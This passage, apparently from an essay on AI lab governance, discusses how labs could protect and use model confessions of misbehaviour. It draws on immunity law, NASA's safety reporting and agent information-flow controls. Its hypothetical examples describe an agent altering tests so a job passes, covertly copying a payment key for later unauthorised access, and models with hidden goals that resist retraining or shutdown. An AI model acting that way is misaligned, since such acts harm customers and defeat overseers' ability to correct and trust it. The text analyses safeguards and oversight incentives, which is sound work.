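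FIDES reduces this problem by hiding restricted text from the agent's main model. The model sees a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the text behind it. If it needs to know something about the text, it can ask a second model that has no tools and may have to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES can treat such short answers more leniently because they leave little room for smuggling anything in or out. This leniency would be a mistake for confessions, because a yes-or-no answer is enough to reveal whether the agent admitted anything.

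The system also doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions from an agent's actions. If the filter team's assistant reads the confession and immediately opens the second test file, anyone who can see its tool calls will learn where to look.

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the system:

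| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES did better than an ordinary agent with added checks in every setting except travel, but it still completed far fewer tasks than an agent without checks. Better models and planning have since narrowed this gap. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a version called Prudentia, which gives the agent the rules so that it can take them into account when planning. With GPT-5 and no human approvals, Prudentia completed 72.7% of the tasks, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. An ordinary agent needed unlimited human approvals to complete about as many (72.3%).

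These figures are only a rough guide for a lab that needs to protect confessions. The researchers were defending agents against malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages, and in the FIDES tests they hid text because it was untrusted, not because it was secret. Nobody appears to have measured the overhead of labelling confessions.

Labels also tend to spread until they cover much of a system. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents working on tasks of 20 tool calls. When four of the calls involved sensitive data, the share of restricted calls was about five percentage points higher with everything routed through a central agent than with direct links between the agents that needed them. Giving the sensitive calls to particular agents helped. A lab could apply this by dedicating one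 assistant to handling confessions.

Gregory and colleagues found that no arrangement of agents could fully prevent the spread, so a system also needs some way to release information. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes one that suits the third party's rulings. An outside authority, which may be a person, approves one exact action, such as sending a particular file to a particular recipient. The label stays on the data, so the next release needs a new approval. Kolluri and colleagues likewise chose not to let their agent ask for secret data to be declared public, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

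In the shipping case, the ruling would let the investigators receive the current test files once. It would not give them access to the rest of the log or allow anyone else to send them the same files later.

### Who should hold the confession?

A custodian inside the lab is the cheapest and quickest choice. Its staff understand the code, and the confession never leaves the company. But they socialise with the investigators and depend on the same executives for promotion. Marquardt and Gregorie argue that a government filter team will inevitably have contact with the prosecutors, and may accidentally pass on material it should withhold. They add that such teams often lack staff, supervision and specialist knowledge. They recommend independent teams, which they admit cost more, but they have an interest in recommending them because their article promotes a consultancy that sells the service.

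An outside auditor could refuse an improper request more easily than an employee could. It would still depend on the lab for its fee and access, and it would need engineers who could recognise a dangerous confession. Under Brewer and Nash's model, an organisation that holds the confession also can't investigate the incident independently. Few organisations have the skills to examine a lab's logs, so choosing one as custodian leaves fewer available to investigate.

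The remaining possibility is a body with no power to punish, and American aviation has had one for 50 years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots had good reason not to tell it about their mistakes. It set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, and in August it arranged for NASA to receive the reports. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, naming NASA in the rules, rather than an unspecified third party, mattered for trust.

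FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA removes identities from safety reports. Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA time-stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It then deletes anything else that might identify the reporter or the other people involved. NASA's *UAS Safety*, a leaflet for drone operators, adds that NASA makes dates, times and locations less specific. In its sister system for railways, NASA also removes the railway company's name.

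The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports, and not to use them or information derived from them to punish anyone. It says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

NASA makes exceptions for accidents and crimes. It sends reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, with the reporter's identity intact. The form from NASA (2021) has a warning in capital letters not to use it for either. A lab that made exceptions, such as for emergencies, should put a similar warning in its request for a confession.

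The FAA can still act if it learns of a violation from another source. It may record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

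The stamped strip is useful here, because it proves when the pilot reported.

In the shipping case, these rules would give much the same results as the protocol. The lab could act against the model if an alert had revealed the tampering, but not if only the confession had. The waiver would not help after an alert, because the model altered the tests deliberately. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA paper, states that voluntary systems usually have to exclude intentional unsafe acts from their protection. A lab that copied this exclusion would lose much of the benefit, because it most needs its models to report deliberate misbehaviour.

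Removing the reporter's identity also works less well for models than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but a lab may have only one coding model, and the name of the altered file would identify the job. A model has nowhere to keep a receipt, but the lab could give the receipt to the person appointed to argue for keeping the promise.

The best custodian depends on what the lab has promised. An internal team is good enough for a promise about how the lab will use confessions, as long as an outsider holds the hashes and a copy of the register. If the lab has promised that nobody with power over the model will read the confessions, it needs an outside body. No body with NASA's role appears to exist for AI.

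### What a small lab could leave out

A lab with a dozen employees can't staff two standing teams. Brewer and Nash prove that the minimum number of people needed equals the number of datasets in the largest conflict class, which here is two. One person could read confessions while another investigated. If the investigator also decided what happened to the model, no second person would review the finding.

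The lab could replace information-flow labels with a simple rule that no AI assistant may open the confession store. This would prevent automatic summaries of the store, but it wouldn't catch a paraphrase that a person typed elsewhere. The register could be a dated text file, which would be easier to alter unless the lab regularly sent a copy to its lawyer. Instead of paying a third party, the lab could refuse every disputed release. That would protect the promise, but investigators would sometimes reach a worse conclusion because they lacked a harmless piece of the log.

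The lab could even do without a filter team by encrypting each confession and leaving it unread until the investigators had signed their finding. Confessions from jobs that nobody investigated would stay sealed. This is cheap and protects very well against taint, but the lab would miss every warning in the sealed confessions, including the one that its shipping charges were wrong.

The freeze, the independent trigger and the signed finding are worth keeping even in the smallest lab, because without them the lab couldn't show that its evidence was independent of the confession. The freeze needs only a short program, and the other two mostly need discipline.

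A lab with only one person to do all this should promise less. It can still keep confessions away from the grader that scores the job, because software can enforce that rule without a second person.

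## Is the wall worth its cost to safety?

A lab with enough staff to run the whole protocol might still have good reason to decide against it. A model's confession may be the only warning of a dangerous fault, and a wall keeps that warning from people who could act on it.

Suppose the shipping agent confesses to something worse than altering a test. While repairing the function, it found a key to the company's payment system and copied it into a script that runs every night, so that later jobs could reach customers' records without permission. The monitor raised no alert. About 3,000 other copies of the model are working on other code. Under the protocol, the filter team may have the script repaired, but the lab has promised not to use anything the model confessed as grounds for restricting it, so the other copies keep working.

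The monitor that Lee and colleagues tested missed more than a third of the attacks the agents themselves reported, so a case like this is quite possible. Barak and colleagues point out that confessions report misbehaviour and don't prevent it, so they make a lab safer only if somebody acts on them. A strict wall would also shut out some of the people most likely to read confessions. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* suggests that confessions could show regulators, internal risk teams and outside auditors how a deployed system broke its rules.

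### Containing the danger without a penalty

A lab could answer this objection with an emergency release. The filter team would tell a response team whatever it needs to know to contain the danger, and the lab still wouldn't penalise the model for what it confessed.

In the example, the agent confesses at 14:06, and by 14:10 the filter engineer has told the responders which key to cancel and which script to delete. The responders go on the exposure register, so they can't investigate this job later. They also read the payment system's access records to see whether anyone has used the key. Those records are now derivative evidence, which the lab may use to protect its customers but not to justify withdrawing the model.

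This works well because the danger is a key in a file. Cancelling the key removes the danger whatever the agent's motive was, and if the confession turns out to be false, the lab has lost only a few minutes.

The other 3,000 copies are harder to deal with. The lab may want to pause them while it searches for similar scripts, but a pause restricts the model's access, which the promise forbids. The lab could add an exception for a pause of up to 72 hours, after which the model returns to work unless independent evidence justifies keeping it out. To decide what counts as containment, the lab could ask what it would have done if it had learned of the key from a bug report that didn't identify who put it there. It would cancel the key, search the other scripts, and perhaps freeze all changes to the payment code, including those by human programmers, but it would have no reason to single out one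 model.

The emergency release fails when the fault is in the model itself. Suppose the agent confesses that it saves every key it finds, in case it needs one later. Deleting a file won't fix that, so when the 72 hours are up, the lab must either redeploy a model it believes is dangerous or break its promise. No responsible lab would redeploy the model, so it shouldn't promise to.

### How an exception empties the promise

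A lab could avoid these difficulties by promising not to use confessions "except where safety requires it". That exception could cover a lot, because nearly every confession worth having has something to do with safety. The people deciding whether it applies will also have just read something alarming, which may make them more willing to invoke it.

A simple calculation shows how much damage a broad exception can do. Suppose a model weighs up whether to confess. It earns a reward for confessing and risks a penalty if the lab uses the confession against it. Only the extra risk matters, because the lab might have found out anyway. Confessing is worthwhile if:

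reward > penalty × P(lab uses the confession) × P(lab would not otherwise have found out)

Suppose the penalty is 20 times as bad as the reward is good. If the lab has a 90% chance of discovering the misbehaviour by other means, the model should confess as long as the exception applies to fewer than half of confessions. That limit falls to 10% if the lab has a 50% chance of discovering the misbehaviour, and to 5% if it has no chance.

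So even a rarely used exception can make silence the better choice for a model when monitoring is weak. That is also when a lab most needs a confession and would be most tempted to use the exception. The calculation doesn't apply to a model that confesses out of trained habit, without considering the consequences.

A narrower exception would name the dangers in advance, such as a working key, a copy of the model running outside the lab's control, or a risk of injury. It would let the lab release only the facts that responders need, and the lab would publish how often it had done so. The lab's promise would be worth something if it had used the exception for 4 of its last 2,000 confessions, but not if it had used it for 900.

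### Is retraining a penalty?

The promise in the protocol still allows the lab to repair its software, which includes the model. Whether the lab may retrain the agent to stop it from saving keys therefore depends on whether retraining counts as a repair or a punishment.

The law gives some support for treating it as a repair. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court majority said the Fifth Amendment privilege protects only against being forced to give testimony that leads to criminal penalties. A witness who admits under immunity that he fitted faulty brakes to a bus can't stop the bus company from replacing them. But a model that reports its own misbehaviour is both the witness and the thing being repaired.

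Punishment also differs from repair in practice, because it depends on how much the offender is to blame rather than on what is wrong. A lab that was repairing a model would retrain one that saved keys out of confusion as readily as one that did so deliberately, and would stop once the fault was gone. It would do the same however it had discovered the fault. Retraining that only affects models that confess is therefore not repair, even if the lab calls it that.

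A lab can also train a model to accept correction. *SIGMA* (2026) includes instructions for a model not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to retrain it or shut it down, and to report its own unsafe behaviour if they ask. A model that fully followed both instructions would confess when asked and accept retraining without any promise, so the promise is for models in which this training has partly failed.

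Those models may see no difference between repair and punishment. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) discuss AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have long-term goals that conflict with their owners'. They count retraining and shutdown as attacks on such a system because both stop it from pursuing its present goals. They also argue that threatening the system with legal sanctions would be pointless, since it already expects its owner to switch it off or reprogram it. By the same reasoning, a promise not to punish the system would mean little if it still expected retraining.

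The shipping agent that changed 12.50 to 12.05 probably had no goal beyond passing the test, so it would have little reason to resist a repair. A model that hides keys for later use might have a goal to protect. The lab can't responsibly promise to leave that goal alone, and the model would have good reason to doubt the promise if it did. As Salib and Goldstein explain, an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80% overlap.

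The lab could offer to make up for the harm instead. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research proposes compensating an AI that reveals its own misalignment (goals that conflict with its developer's) if the lab withdraws it from service against its wishes. According to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a lab could pay by donating to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could have the money spent on anything harmless, such as a favourite cause or computing time. Most of the money would probably stay invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

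Under this arrangement, the lab could retrain the model openly and still leave it better off for having confessed. But paying for evidence of bad goals gives a model a reason to fake them. Redwood proposes paying only if the AI really was scheming and could help, which would require better tests of a model's motives than labs have now.

### A promise that the model can't check

A model that receives a promise from the lab can't inspect the confession store or read the exposure register to check that the lab is keeping it, and the copy that confessed has usually stopped running before the lab could break the promise. Redwood notes a similar imbalance in negotiations, where people keep what they learn from the AI but the AI, by default, forgets the conversation.

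Whether a model believes the promise matters little for OpenAI's present method, because separate rewards shape the model's behaviour either way. It matters much more for promises about what the lab will do later. Redwood Research considers making credible commitments the main difficulty in making deals with AIs. It suggests that a lab can compensate for an AI's doubts by offering more, although an implausibly generous offer may seem suspicious.

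A lab can't make immunity more generous in this way. At best, immunity leaves the model as well off as if it had kept quiet, so a model with any doubt about the immunity is better off keeping quiet unless it also gains something by confessing. In the calculation above, expecting the lab to break its promise one time in ten has the same effect as an exception that covers 10% of confessions.

Salib and Goldstein give a more formal reason for doubt. They consider granting AIs basic protections, such as a right not to have their goals altered without consent, and treat each protection as a transfer of value from people to the AI. In one example, people gain 5,000 units of value if they control the AI and it obeys. The AI would get 1,000 by fighting, so it will obey only if it receives more than that. People would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so they will choose control only if they keep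 more than that. Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 satisfies both. If control is worth only 3,999, no transfer works, because giving the AI more than 1,000 leaves people with less than 3,000.

The figures are invented, and the example is about conflict with very capable AIs, but a promise about confessions faces the same difficulty. The promise has to be worth something to the model, and the lab has to be better off keeping it than breaking it. This is easy when the model confesses to altering a test, because the lab gains very little by penalising one confessed case and wants thousands more confessions. If the model confesses to hiding a key to the payment system, the lab could gain much more by breaking its word. The promise is therefore less believable the more serious the offence.

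Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs the right to make contracts, partly because contracts would replace one enormous gamble with many small exchanges that benefit both sides. Rewarding a model for each honest confession is a little like one of these exchanges, except that the model can't sue if the lab withholds the reward.

A lab can make its word more credible. Redwood recommends keeping small promises first, setting money aside, and publishing the commitments. Forethought's draft policy reserves special tags for statements that the lab guarantees are honest. A compliance officer reviews how staff have used the tags and publishes a report every quarter, and the policy protects whistleblowers. The lab also adds its internal records of the policy to the training data for new models, without removing evidence of violations, so later models could judge the lab by what it had done.

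A lab with a filter team would have to leave the content of confessions out of these records to avoid tainting future monitors. It could still include the number of confessions, the rulings on disputed releases and the known breaches.

Finnveden also wants labs to avoid staging fake versions of situations in which they would need an AI to trust them. For confessions, this would rule out an experiment that promises a model immunity and then breaks the promise to see how the model reacts. A lab could still test honestly whether its promise matters by making a real promise to some copies of a model and none to others, keeping it, and comparing how often each group confesses.

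### The two justices who wanted full immunity

Even if a model believes the promise, the lab has to be able to keep it. Justices Douglas and Marshall dissented in *Kastigar* because they thought nobody could enforce a ban on derivative use. They wanted witnesses to have full transactional immunity, as under the older statutes.

Marshall's main argument was that only the prosecutors know how they found their evidence. The majority required them to prove an independent source, but he expected them to just assert one, since the witness would have no evidence to the contrary. He also thought good faith was not enough, because an investigation may involve hundreds of employees and an honest prosecutor can't be certain that none of them used the testimony.

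Douglas added that the ban could be self-defeating, because a witness who expects their testimony to lead to a conviction may stay silent, even if a court jails them for it. He also quoted Justice Brennan's argument, from an earlier case, that full immunity makes the legal position clear to both sides. The court only has to decide whether the new charge relates to what the witness said, and doesn't need to trace where the evidence came from.

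Justice Powell, writing for the five-justice majority, answered that the statute prohibits every use of the testimony, including as a lead or as a reason to focus on the witness. Because prosecutors bore the burden of proof, witnesses did not have to depend on their good faith. He also thought that full immunity would give witnesses too much, since people who stay silent can still be prosecuted on other evidence. Even when police force a suspect to confess, the courts exclude the confession but still allow a prosecution, and Powell saw no reason why lawful questioning should restrict the government more.

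Marshall thought it was wrong to compare an immunity law to the exclusion of a coerced confession. Exclusion partly makes up for misconduct that has already happened, whereas an immunity law authorises the questioning in advance, so prosecutors have time to consider whether the testimony is worth giving up the case.

Later cases give some support to both sides. In the Blackwater case, a Kastigar hearing uncovered misuse that the prosecutors had denied, as the majority would have hoped. In Kilroy's case, the court accepted the government's proof even though an investigator had passed on a summary he could barely remember, the kind of gap that worried Marshall.

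Marshall's objection is even more serious for a lab. Powell's answer depends on a defendant who demands proof and a judge who examines it, and a model has neither unless the lab provides them. But a lab can keep much better records than a prosecutor could in 1972. Its software can freeze the log before the confession and record everyone who opens the file, so far less has to be taken on trust.

### The wall and its alternatives

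A lab that agreed with Douglas and Marshall could offer full amnesty for whatever a model confessed. It would not have to trace any evidence, and all its staff could read the confession. But it could not penalise the confessed act even if an alert had revealed it first.

Amnesty would also work differently in a lab than in court. Prosecutors can decide case by case whether a witness's testimony is valuable enough to justify amnesty. A lab that asks for a confession after every job would be offering amnesty for everything, and a model could protect itself by confessing to every offence it could think of. Penalising inaccurate confessions would discourage this, but only if the lab could identify them.

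Instead of building a wall, the lab could copy OpenAI and only keep confessions from affecting the reward for the main task, or it could make no promise and use confessions however it liked. The table compares all four policies.

| Policy | What it protects | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards only | Honest confessions, from pressure during training | The model keeps rewards it earned by cheating, and the lab gets no independent check | Later uses of confessions won't discourage models from confessing |
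| Wall with a ban on derivative use | The promise about penalties, and the independence of other evidence | Staff, delay, and the power to restrict a model when only its confession reveals the fault | The lab can show where its evidence came from |
| Full amnesty for confessed acts | The promise, through a rule that is easy to check | The power to penalise those acts even with independent evidence | Honest reports are worth more than penalties |
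| Open use with no promise | Users and the public, through the fastest response | Independent evidence, and perhaps the honesty of later confessions | Models will keep confessing whatever happens to them |

A lab gives up less than a criminal court does by granting amnesty, because it has little use for punishment as such and mainly wants to repair the model and prevent harm. It gives up very little if the amnesty allows both. But an amnesty that forbids retraining or withdrawal is more dangerous than the wall, because the lab would have to keep using a model it had independently found to be unsafe.

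The evidence for open use is better than one might expect. Most of the agents in Lee and colleagues' tests reported their attacks even though they had been given no promise. But the researchers had trained them to report, and they might stop if reports repeatedly led to penalties.

Using the wall to get independent evidence compromises safety much less than using it to ban derivative use. To get independent evidence, a lab only has to keep the confession from its investigators and monitors until they have signed their findings. Responders can act on the confession at once, so the lab can still restrict a dangerous model, and everyone else can read it after the findings are signed. Combined with separate rewards, this is probably the best option for most labs, since it delays an investigator's access by only a few days.

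A ban on derivative use is much harder to justify, because no published test appears to show that it makes models more honest. Such a ban would be reasonable for minor offences such as altered tests, where the lab can fix the problem without penalising anyone. For serious faults, the lab should tell its models in advance that it may retrain or withdraw them because of what they confess. It can still give them a reason to confess by offering compensation.
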